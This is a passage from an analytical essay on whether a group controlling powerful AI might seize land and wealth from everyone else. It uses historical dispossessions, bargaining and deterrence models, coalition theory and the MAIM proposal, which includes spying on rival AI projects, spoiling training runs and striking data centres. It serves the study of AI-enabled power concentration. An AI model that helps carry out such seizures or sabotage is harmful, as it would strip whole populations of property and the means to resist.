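Kades also argues that compact settlement helped the government acquire land cheaply by reducing wild game and spreading disease. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) builds this into a formal model. In the model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, including threats and cutting people off from food as well as physical attacks. The Indigenous group then chooses how strongly to resist. Finally, the settlers offer a price for the land, and if the group refuses, they go to war.

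In this game-theory model, settlers use violence to reduce the compensation they have to pay. They use more of it when violence is easier for them or resistance is harder for the other side. Drones and AI surveillance would make violence easier and resistance harder. Activists who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the compensation. The model doesn't estimate how large these effects were, but it explains how the weaker side could sign a treaty without having had much choice.

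Dependence also has a different effect here than in the oil states. The more the Indigenous group relies on the settlers' economy, the more it values what the settlers offer, and the more likely they are to buy its land instead of seizing it. People who had lost their jobs to AI and lived on payments from its owners would be in a similar position. A controlling group might get their land or votes without violence by offering a larger payment, but the people who accepted would then have nothing left to bargain with.

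### Four cases compared

In the following four cases, the people whose labour the powerful wanted often did not fare best, so usefulness doesn't seem to be what kept people alive.

| Case | What the powerful wanted | Use for the people's labour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Highlands, about 1750–1860 | Pasture for sheep | Varied, and fell sharply in the end | Landlords evicted tens of thousands, most of whom survived |
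| Chatham Islands, from 1835 | The islands | Some, after the conquest | Invaders killed about a sixth of the people and enslaved the rest |
| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | Rubber and ivory | Great | Probably millions died |
| Germany, 1939–1945 | Savings, hospital beds and a "healthy" nation | Little or none | The state killed at least 200,000 disabled people in Germany and occupied Europe |

Scottish Highland chiefs once valued their tenants as fighting men. After the government broke the clans' military power in 1746, the chiefs valued tenants for their rent, and sheep farmers could usually pay more. On the Sutherland estate, agents cleared whole valleys and moved the people to small plots on the coast, where they were supposed to live by fishing. The agents burned houses so that nobody could return. One agent, Patrick Sellar, stood trial in 1816 over deaths during the evictions, and the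 jury acquitted him.

Landlords on the western coast and islands behaved differently for a time, because they needed workers to gather and burn kelp, a seaweed that yielded alkali for soap and glass. They supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. When the price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s, many began to pay for their tenants' passage overseas, and some forced them to go. The landlord and tenant families were often the same as before, so it's hard to attribute the change to the landlords' character. The need for workers had kept the tenants in place without making them free or prosperous, and once it ended, the landlords wanted them to leave, though not to die. When potato blight struck in 1846, charities, the government and some landlords supplied food, and far fewer people died than in Ireland.

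The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, followed an ancestral law against killing. Late in 1835 about 900 Māori arrived, many with guns. War had pushed them from their own land. There were about 1,700 Moriori. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but a council decided to keep the law and offer to share the islands. The invaders attacked before the Moriori could make the offer. They killed about 300 people and enslaved the survivors, and by 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. In 1870 a colonial court awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to the invaders because they had conquered it.

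By their own choice, the Moriori posed almost no danger to attackers, and their offer to share did not protect them. But the invaders put the survivors to work, so this is not a clear example of a people whose labour nobody wanted. Most of the deaths came after the conquest, when people the invaders had decided to keep died from disease, harsh treatment and despair.

Leopold II of Belgium ruled a territory in the Congo as his private possession and depended on its people to collect wild rubber. His soldiers took women hostage until their husbands met a quota, and killed or mutilated people in villages that fell short. Most of the deaths were from hunger and disease. Nobody took a census, so estimates of the death toll range from about one million to more than ten million.

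The killings in Leopold's Congo seem to contradict the idea that rulers keep workers alive because they need their labour. That reason failed there because the people giving the orders didn't bear the loss. An agent earned a bonus on that year's rubber and would probably be back in Europe before the shortage of workers mattered. If a village was empty, he could send soldiers to the next one. A foreign campaign publicised the atrocities, and Belgium took the territory away from Leopold in 1908.

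The Nazi killing of disabled people is the closest past case of a government killing people because it had no use for them. Officials sent hospitals a form to ask what work each patient did, and doctors used the answers to help decide who would die. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the programme's staff gassed about 70,000 people. They calculated that these deaths would save about 885 million marks over ten years, or roughly 1,260 marks a year for each victim.

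Relatives became suspicious when they received urns and implausible death notices. Some complained, and several Protestant and Catholic clergymen protested to the authorities. In August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens von Galen, denounced the killings in a sermon, warning that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody who grew old or came home crippled from the war would be safe. Hitler halted the gassing of hospital patients three weeks later.

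The protests probably contributed to this, but historians disagree about how much, partly because the programme had already killed about as many people as planned. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and overdose until the end of the war. The regime moved many of the programme's staff to occupied Poland, where they ran death camps for Jews. The German churches made no comparable protest on behalf of Jews. Protest forced the regime to be more discreet, and it helped people most when their relatives were Germans whose support the regime wanted.

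Galen's warning depended on his listeners being able to imagine becoming useless one day. Members of a controlling group would not have that fear, because their position would rest on owning the machines rather than on being able to work.

### What decided who lived

Four cases are too few to show how often any of this happens, particularly since these were chosen because they differ. They can still show that people's survival doesn't depend simply on whether those in power want their labour. Millions may have died in the Congo while their ruler wanted their labour, and most Highland tenants survived after their landlords stopped wanting theirs.

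Rich countries today also support large numbers of people who will never work again. Public pensions cost the average OECD country roughly 8 per cent of national output. Germany's output in 1940 was more than 100 billion marks, so the annual saving claimed for the killing programme was less than 0.1 per cent of it. Expense can't explain why rich countries support their pensioners while Nazi Germany killed its victims. Pensioners vote, have working children, and belong to a group that nearly everyone expects to join, while the Nazis had decided that their victims' lives were worth nothing.

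The German case is the most worrying of the four for anyone who hopes that abundance from AI will make rulers generous. The small savings probably served mainly to justify killings that the perpetrators already favored for ideological reasons. If so, they would have killed the same people even if the savings had been smaller.

Where people wanted land and didn't particularly hate its inhabitants, they more often drove them off than set out to kill them all. This makes sense, because a sheep farmer who wants a valley only needs its tenants to leave. Killing everyone is more work, and people fight harder when they can't escape. These cases suggest that the chance of deliberate killing, given dispossession, has usually been well below one, though they don't provide a figure. But the Cherokee and Moriori deaths show how many people can die even when those taking the land don't set out to kill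 everyone.

Driving people off their land also requires somewhere for them to go. Evicted Highlanders went to the coast, the Lowland cities and Canada. The US government sent the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma, and later took much of that land too. A controlling group could let everyone else live on whatever land it didn't want, but if it wanted nearly all of the Earth's land, eviction would be hard to distinguish from killing because most people would have nowhere to go.

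### Poor takers and rich ones

The people who took land or lives in these cases were all poor compared with a group enriched by powerful AI. The Māori who invaded the Chathams had lost their homes. A settler on the American frontier might double his wealth with a single farm, and Leopold had spent so much on the Congo that he needed loans from the Belgian state before rubber made him rich. Most of them stood to gain far more than the controlling group in the earlier example, which gained only 0.1 per cent by taking the last unit from everyone else. An extremely rich group would therefore probably not go as far for the sake of wealth as they did.

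Wealth does not guarantee that owners will leave the people on their land alone. Lord Stafford, whose wife owned the Sutherland estate, was by some accounts the richest man in Britain when the estate evicted tenants in the great clearances. He and his wife spent heavily on roads, harbours and new farms, and for years the estate cost them more than it earned. They could easily have afforded to let the tenants stay, but they thought they were improving the land and considered the people in the valleys an obstacle to a better-run county. An owner with an open-ended project and obedient machines could see the people of a whole continent the same way.

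People who seized land in the past also faced constraints that a group controlling powerful AI might not. They had to pay soldiers, answer to courts or worry about foreign opinion, and even Leopold lost his colony because he couldn't silence critics outside it. Abundance would give such a group less to gain from taking what others have, but obedient AI would also make taking it less risky. Very few powers in history have been both rich and almost impossible to resist. The closest example may be the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons.

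## When the threat of retaliation prevents seizure

Even people whom nobody can defeat may leave others alone if an attack would cost them more than it brought in. Let *G* be what a group would gain by seizing everything, *q* the chance that the seizure succeeds, and *C* the expected cost of trying. Deterrence holds when

*qG* < *C*.

Opponents can deter a seizure by making it likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or by making it painful even if it succeeds, which they call deterrence by punishment. If the gain is worth 10 and the seizure has a 90 per cent chance of success, the group expects to gain 9. An opponent with a 5 per cent chance of doing damage worth 100 adds an expected loss of 5, so the group goes ahead. If that chance rises to 10 per cent, the expected loss is 10 and the group holds back.

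A very rich group should be easy to deter if it no longer cares about getting richer, because the last 0.1 per cent of wealth isn't worth even a small risk of war. Fanatics and people with open-ended projects would take larger risks, and so would a group that expected to lose everything if it waited.

Rival states can make the most frightening threats. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, which built them without a rich economy. But governments mostly retaliate on behalf of themselves and their allies. When the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians in the 1970s, no nuclear power went to war to stop them. Vietnam overthrew them, mainly because they kept raiding Vietnamese territory. Foreign governments might show the same restraint toward a controlling group that dispossessed only its own country's citizens.

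Other owners of powerful AI could retaliate against a seizure with cyberattacks, drones or supply cutoffs, but they too would act mainly in their own interest. Everyone else would have to rely on strikes, sabotage and revolt.

### What a population can still threaten

The best-known evidence on whether ordinary people can force out a government comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede, and classed each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly helped bring that result about. By this measure, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones.

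The two political scientists think the size of the campaigns explains much of the difference. Joining a march takes less strength and commitment than joining a guerrilla band, and the average nonviolent campaign drew about 200,000 people, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. Some soldiers and officials probably have relatives in a campaign that size, so they hesitate to use force against it. Strikes and boycotts also cost the government's business allies money.

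The comparison may overstate how well peaceful methods work, because people may choose them against governments that already look shaky. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this, but nobody can assign countries at random to one kind of uprising or the other. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley also pointed out in 2018 that the label "nonviolent" covers a good deal of rioting.

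Nonviolent campaigns have since succeeded less often, even without robot police to suppress them. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that their success rate fell from 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent after 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns fell to about 8 per cent. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns also fell, from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth suggests that organisers had come to rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, and that governments had learned how to divide and outlast the campaigns.

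The most instructive failure is Bahrain's uprising of 2011, which more than 6 per cent of the population joined. Chenoweth had once observed that no campaign in the data failed after 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak, but later named Bahrain as an exception. The monarchy survived. It had recruited many of its police and soldiers abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support it. Few of the people facing the crowd had relatives in it, and a machine army would have none.

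Automation would therefore remove strikes and soldiers' reluctance to fire, the main reasons the successful campaigns worked. Foreign governments could still impose sanctions, but these would have little effect on a group that made everything it needed. Protest could still divide the controlling group, since its members would have friends and families and might have moral objections. Such a division would depend on the group having more than a few members, and on those members seeing what happens to everyone else.

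Sabotage looks more promising, because AI depends on large buildings full of expensive equipment. In 2013 unknown gunmen disabled 17 transformers at an electrical substation near San Jose, California, in under an hour, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that data centres' guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders, not to stop missiles. A population without missiles would have to get past these defences. It might do real damage once, but a group with good surveillance would make a second attempt much harder.

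### Why enemies usually have a deal to make

A weak threat can still give a group some bargaining power. Settlers and tribes had a reason to trade land because a deal spared both sides the losses of a fight. The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to wars in general in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked why enemies ever fight when such deals exist.

Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1. The weaker side would win all of it in a war with probability *p*, and fighting would do damage worth *w* to the weaker side and *s* to the stronger side. The weaker side expects *p* − *w* from war, so it should accept any share larger than that. The stronger side expects 1 − *p* − *s*, so it should be willing to leave the weaker side anything up to *p* + *s*. Both sides would therefore do better with peace if the weaker side got any share between *p*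 − *w* and *p* + *s*, and such a share exists as long as fighting harms at least one side.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational enemies might fight anyway:

- Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff.
- One side can't trust the other to keep the deal.
- They can't divide what they are fighting over, though Fearon thinks this is seldom a real obstacle, because one side can usually compensate the other.

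His theory is about how to avoid violence, and a deal that avoids violence can still be terrible. If war would cost the weaker side 0.1, the possible deals look like this:

| Weaker side's chance of winning | Stronger side's cost of fighting | Least the weaker side would accept | Most the stronger side would leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
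| 1% | 0.001 | 0 | 0.011 |

Nobody fights in any of these rows, yet in the last one the weaker side keeps at most about 1 per cent and might get nothing. A fall in the cost of war hurts the weaker side as much as a fall in its chance of winning. In the third row, the group still shares up to 11 per cent, almost entirely to avoid the expense of a war, and cheap, obedient machines remove that reason to share as well.

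Even 1 per cent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold could be a generous share to leave to everyone else. But the stronger side could make a new demand every year, and each time people would do better to give in than to fight. Bargaining theory gives a reason to expect little bloodshed between a controlling group and everyone else, but almost no assurance that people would keep their property.

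### A rival who is running out of time

A deal is most likely to break down when one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose everything at stake is worth 1, and a rival has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today that would cost each side 0.1. The rival can expect 0.3 from fighting, and the controlling group can expect 0.5. Both would prefer a permanent settlement that gave the rival 0.35 and the group 0.65. But the group's AI is improving fast, and in a year the rival will be able to get 0.1 at most.

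The rival has no reason to trust that settlement, because the group could cut the rival's share to 0.1 a year from now, when the rival would be too weak to respond. Unless something makes the better promise credible, the rival attacks now, even though it bears the group no ill will and both sides will regret the damage.

The group could try paying in advance. Suppose this year's output makes up a tenth of everything the two will ever divide. If the group handed over all of it, the rival would get 0.1 now and a tenth of the remaining 0.9 later, for a total of 0.19, which is still less than 0.3. An advance payment can keep the peace only if present output makes up at least about 22 per cent of the total. Rapid growth puts nearly all the value in the future, so the faster AI is expected to enrich its owners, the smaller the share of the total they can offer today to reassure the rival.

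In the example, the side that is falling behind attacks the side that is pulling ahead while it still can, which reverses the usual picture of who attacks whom.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was in roughly the position of the rising group from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. It had the only atomic bombs in the world during that time and did not use them to take over anything. People who expect a controlling group to behave decently sometimes cite this example.

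A less comforting explanation is that the United States couldn't have won. According to declassified figures that the historian David Rosenberg published in 1982, the American stockpile held 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. None was assembled, and a team of 39 men needed about two days to put one together. In May 1949 a committee of officers reviewed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Red Army from overrunning western Europe. In the deterrence condition, *q* was low, and *C* was very high because America's allies were within reach of Soviet tanks.

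Motive may have mattered as much. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947. Occupying the Soviet Union would have required millions of them to return. Many officials also thought a surprise attack would be wrong. In a secret 1950 policy paper, the government rejected preventive war, partly because it would probably fail and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

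American leaders also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, so a president who feared losing the monopoly would have felt little urgency. Some people outside government did feel it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, the philosopher Britain had imprisoned for his pacifism in 1918, proposed striking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power. He usually proposed threatening war first, and fighting only if the Soviets refused international control of atomic energy.

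All these explanations predict the same peace, so we can't tell from one case which of them caused it. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint in 2026, points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. He argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others acquired the bomb, and that the same logic may apply to AI.

The first half of this is plainly true, and it matters that Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second half is much more doubtful. The United States did not use nuclear weapons during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949, when it still had its monopoly, or in Korea, when the Soviets had only a handful of bombs and could barely reach America. But the United States was not fighting anyone directly between 1945 and 1949, so those years were a weak test of its restraint. The record fits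 a weaker version of Basu's claim, that a country with a nuclear monopoly may do things in war that it would not do to an enemy able to retaliate.

Nuclear bombs were also a poor tool for dispossession, because they could destroy a city but not run it. A president who wanted Soviet farms or factories would still have needed an army of Americans willing to go and hold them. Obedient machines could take a factory intact and then work in it. America's four-year nuclear monopoly is therefore weak evidence about what a group with such machines would do, and most of the differences between the two cases make the AI case look worse.

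### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a monopoly is dangerous, a rival might try to stop one from forming. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, expects governments to do this, as do his co-authors, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology founder Alexandr Wang. In the situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

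Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe steps. States begin by spying on one another's AI projects. They can then sabotage them covertly, for example by having an insider or a hacker spoil a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would tell one another what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, and let inspectors in.

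The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state attacks first to stop a rival from gaining an irreversible advantage, whereas a nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack. The state that attacks first is in the same position as the rival who could get 0.3 today and 0.1 later. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the underlying forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if someone else develops superintelligence alone.

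Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND objected that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes this objection in order to answer it. If sole control of superintelligence is worth 100 and the attempt costs 5, a government that weighs only expected gain against cost should go ahead unless it thinks its rivals' sabotage is at least 95 per cent likely to work. That threshold rises as the prize gets larger.

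Sabotage is probably not close to reliable enough to stop a rival's AI project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, describes the limits of each method. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved version if someone tampers with it. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have. Missiles would have trouble hitting enough of a computing network spread over many sites. In the war games the paper's author had seen, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both down without stopping either.

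If sabotage only delays a project, states would have to threaten something worse. MIRI argues that this replaces a fairly stable threat of denial with a much more dangerous threat of punishment by attacking power grids or cities. It accepts that leaders dislike risk, so a high chance of failure might deter them even when the expected gains outweigh the expected losses.

Rivals also have to know when to act. Hendrycks proposes a red line at the point where thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. But companies approach that point gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the research than the last, so there may be no clear day when the line is crossed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to see one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Inspections would help,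 but MIRI points out that states are supposed to win them by threatening sabotage, and they can't make that threat precise until they have the inspections.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack, and that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective.

Hendrycks and Khoja think many critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that states can fear sabotage without knowing who might carry it out, and that vague red lines can still deter. For example, no rival has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argue that states racing for superintelligence would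 be tempted to attack one another anyway, so a known set of escalating responses is better than improvisation. Even a state that pressed on, they say, would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

The reply about vagueness seems right, and so does the claim that the danger comes from the race itself, but neither shows that sabotage would succeed. At best, sabotage would delay the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja say something close to this when they describe MAIM as a way to get through some years until states can verify one another's conduct. MIRI would rather set the threshold much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders can see a chip factory more easily than a clever piece of software, but states would then have to give up many of the benefits of AI.

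Events in 2026 provided some evidence about physical retaliation against data centres. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. AP reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from the firefighting. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain again, with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), though this is a claim by one side in a war. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the company's facilities in both countries were still offline.

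So a country far weaker than the United States can put an American company's data centres out of action for half a year, which supports the claim that such buildings are easy to hit. But the effect on Amazon's services was local and limited, and Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, more or less as MIRI would have predicted. Nothing in the reports suggests that Iran was trying to stop an AI project. A developer training one very large model in one place might be more vulnerable than a cloud business with sites in 39 regions, and it would have a good reason to spread its computing across several sites, as Amazon does.

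The war is also an awkward precedent for MAIM. In 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared their proposal to American efforts to forestall Iran's nuclear programme. Whatever those efforts achieved, Iran was firing drones at data centres six months later. In a 2026 commentary, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth thinks the AI race resembles a game of Chicken more than the settled deterrence of the later Cold War. He borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither wants a fire, but either might start one by pushing the other too far.

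Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would protect governments only from one another. The US and Chinese governments could each keep the other from pulling ahead while taking whatever they liked from their own people. Everyone else would benefit only indirectly, because several controlling groups would survive instead of one, and at least one of them might object to what the others were doing.

### Threats that invite a first strike

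It might seem to follow that people should keep, or acquire, as much power to hurt a controlling group as they can. The trouble is that a group compares attacking with waiting, and waiting next to people who could ruin you is not free. Let *W* be the loss the group expects if it leaves its opponents as they are. A successful seizure removes that danger as well as bringing in the gain, so deterrence now requires

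*q*(*G* + *W*) < *C*.

The group described earlier is so rich that taking everything else is worth only 1 to it. With a 90 per cent chance of success and an expected cost of 5, it has no reason to attack, since 0.9 is far below 5. But if there is a 10 per cent chance of a revolt in which the group would lose 100, *W* is 10 and the left-hand side rises to 9.9. If the expected cost of attacking is still 5, the group now has a reason to crush people whose property it had no interest in taking.

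The revolt's organisers would say that their strength also raises *C*. It may, but to help deter seizure it must raise *C* by more than it raises *qW*, and that depends on the kind of strength. A secret plan to seize the data centres keeps the group afraid but is worth little once the police have found it. A force that could survive an attack and make the occupation miserable, but could not march on the capital, adds a great deal to *C* and hardly anything to *W*. Schelling similarly argued that nuclear missiles that can survive a first strike are safer for both sides than missiles that are useful only for launching one.

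Switzerland made this kind of threat in the Second World War. Its army placed explosives in the Alpine rail tunnels that Germany and Italy used for freight, ready to blow them up if either country invaded. The design is hard to fault, because the charges threatened nobody who stayed out. Historians disagree about how much they contributed to Switzerland's survival, since Germany also found Swiss banks and factories useful.

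A population facing a controlling group would have trouble copying the Swiss, who could threaten a tunnel that their neighbours needed. A group with a fully automated economy may need nothing that other people hold, so people would have to build their deterrent while the group still needed something they could threaten. This would take time, and if the group noticed, it would have a strong reason to attack before they finished.

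## Coalitions against a would-be taker

Most people would struggle to build a deterrent in time, but the owners of powerful AI already have force of their own and property to lose. If one of them began dispossessing people, the others might fear being next. According to an old argument about thieves and juntas, this fear makes a group hesitate to rob anyone. Several economists have built models that help show when the fear would have this effect.

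### A world where the stronger simply takes

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy with no property rights. Everyone knows how strong everyone else is, and a stronger person can take anything a weaker one has and loses nothing by doing so. Nobody can form an alliance.

Suppose the only goods are houses, one for each person. The strongest person takes the house he likes best, the next strongest takes the best of those left, and so on down to the weakest, who gets the last one. The result is an equilibrium, because nobody prefers a house he could take to the one he has. It is also efficient in the economist's sense, since no reshuffling could please one person without displeasing another. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017) shows that the same order of picking applies to food or land under fairly weak assumptions, in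 a version where a strong person can rob several weaker ones at once.

In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, the weak keep something only because there is a limit to how much the strong can consume. If ten people share 100 loaves and nobody can eat more than 10, everyone eats. If the strongest can use 95, the next strongest gets 5 and the other eight get nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that people's desire for wealth has no such limit, but they leave out the wish for status and influence, as standard models of markets do. So without alliances, what everyone else keeps depends on how much the strongest person wants.

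### Adding alliances

The strongest person may still be weaker than several others together. James Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) models a world in which any group can rob a less powerful one, and the robbery always succeeds and loses the robbers nothing. Jordan looks for divisions of wealth that would last if people thought ahead, and treats them as a balance of power.

In the simplest case, wealth is the only source of power. Suppose Ada has 50 units, and Ben and Cy have 25 each. Ada is twice as strong as Ben, so she could rob him if Cy stood aside. But she would then have 75 units to Cy's 25 and could rob Cy too. If Cy sees this coming, he helps Ben to protect himself, even if he doesn't care about Ben. Together they can match Ada's 50, and nobody loses anything.

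If Ada had 51 units, Ben and Cy could not save themselves even by uniting. In this case, according to *Dollar voting*, any alliance with more than half the wealth can take everything, including an alliance of one person.

Equal shares among four people can also be stable if people can tell who would be robbed next. Suppose each has 25 units. Three of them could rob the fourth and have about 33 each. Two of those three could then rob the third, leaving two people with 50 each, neither able to beat the other. If everyone knows who the second victim would be, he sides with the first victim and the attack fails. If nobody knows, each attacker has a two in three chance of ending up with 50, an average of about 33, more than the 25 he started with. A gambler would attack, but someone who already had all he wanted would not risk losing it for more, so the fear of being next is strongest in people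 who have enough to be satisfied.

A small change in anyone's wealth will usually upset these balances, because each of Jordan's stable sets contains only a finite number of divisions of wealth. Jordan later found in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient arrangement. For example, two owners of AI might have to turn down a trade that would make them both richer, because it would make one of them too strong.

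The models also treat bystanders differently from the popular argument. In pillage games, only people whose interests are at stake resist (Rowat and Kerber 2014, *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*). *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia 2015) covers a version in which numbers matter more than wealth, but even there the robbers need not make up half of all the players. If three people rob two and the other 95 expect to be unaffected, the robbery succeeds. A coalition against a taker therefore has to include people he has not yet attacked, and they will join only if they believe he will attack them later or if they object to what he is doing.

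Rowat and Kerber set out another version that shows how numbers and wealth combine. A group's power is the sum, over its members, of

wealth + *v*,

where *v* is what each person adds to a fight just by being there. Suppose one owner has 90 units and a hundred other people have 10 units between them. If *v* is 1, the owner's power is 91 and everyone else's is 110, so they can hold him off. If *v* is 0.5, his power is 90.5 and theirs is only 60. The balance tips at a *v* of about 0.8. When machines do the fighting, an extra person adds little, so *v* falls towards zero and only wealth counts.

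### Alliances that don't turn on themselves

Winning coalitions have often gone on to purge their own members. The economist Gordon Tullock expected the members of a junta to plot against one another until only one man remained. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote his account and agree that nothing in such a regime ensures an orderly transfer of power or protects its members from one another. But in their own model, set out in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), a coalition can stop shrinking while it still has more than one member.

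In the model, each person has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of a group's total power can remove the rest and divide the spoils in proportion to its members' power. A subgroup of those who remain can then do the same. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup can gain by turning on the others. In this model, that means every subgroup strong enough to do so would afterwards have some of its own members removed by the others.

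In a group whose members have power 3, 4 and 5, a subgroup needs more than 6 of the total 12 to remove the others. No member has that much alone, but any two do together. If the members with 3 and 4 remove the one with 5, the member with 4 then has more than half of their combined 7 and removes the one with 3. The member with 3 can see this in advance and refuses to take part. The weaker member of either other pair would refuse for the same reason, so the three stay together even if they detest one another.

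Now add a fourth party, who can't join them safely if he is stronger than any two of them combined.

| Fourth party's power | Total | What the three allies hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 12, or 55% | The allies remove him |
| 12 | 24 | 12, or 50% | Neither side can remove the other |
| 13 | 25 | 12, or 48% | He removes all of them |

A party with 10 is twice as strong as any of the allies but still loses to them combined. He could try to split them by offering the member with 5 a partnership, but once the other two were gone, he would be twice as strong as his partner. Allies who think ahead would therefore refuse such an offer. At 13, he can win without a partner, even if the allies stay loyal to each other.

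The size of a coalition also affects whether its members turn on each other. If four people have nearly equal power, three can remove the fourth without fearing that they will be next, because a group of three is stable. By the same reasoning, the next stable size is seven, so a controlling group of ten near-equals would remove three members and then stop. Tullock was therefore right to expect a purge, but he wrongly assumed that it must continue until only one person is left.

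### What the fear does for everyone else

In the model, members are safe from one another because each has power that the others need for their own safety. People with no power lack this protection. If the members with power 3, 4 and 5 rob a population whose power is zero, the balance among the three stays the same, so none has a new reason to fear the others. Dividing the loot in proportion to their power would preserve that balance.

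The common argument that people leave others alone because they could be next therefore needs a further reason. The spoils might make one member too strong, or the attack might reveal that he is more ruthless than the others had thought. Members might also expect to be weak themselves one day and want a rule of respecting property to survive until then. Acemoglu and his co-authors include none of these reasons in their calculations.

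A population with even modest power can do much better. Suppose ordinary people can organise a force with power 2. The owners with 3 and 4 could join them against the owner with 5, forming a coalition with a total power of 9. No member could remove the other two alone. Any two could remove the third, but they would then turn on each other, as before. Both owners would prefer this coalition to the old one because their shares would be larger. The owner with 3, for example, would get 3 out of 9 instead of 3 out of 12. The population would get two ninths of everything.

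If the population's power were only 0.5, the owner with 4 would outweigh the owner with 3 and the population combined. The owner with 3 would know this and stay with the original group of three. In this example, ordinary people become useful allies once their power exceeds 1, the difference between the two owners, even if they are much weaker than either owner.

That is more hopeful than the bargaining models, in which a population with little chance of winning gets almost nothing. But it depends on the owners being divided and closely matched, and on ordinary people being able to act together. A million people who each have a tiny amount of power would not affect the outcome if they couldn't coordinate.

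### How AI changes the numbers

If advances in AI speed up further AI research, one owner may gain power faster than the rest. Suppose the member with power 5 grows stronger while the other two stay as they are. Once he passes 7, their combined power, he can remove them both. That would take about 15 months if his power grew 30 per cent a year, and less than six months if it doubled every year.

The others can see this coming and still fail to stop it. The members with 3 and 4 could remove their growing partner now, but the one with 4 would then remove the one with 3, so the weakest member loses whether he acts or waits. To prevent the second betrayal, he would need a fourth ally or an assurance from the member with 4 that their power alone can't provide.

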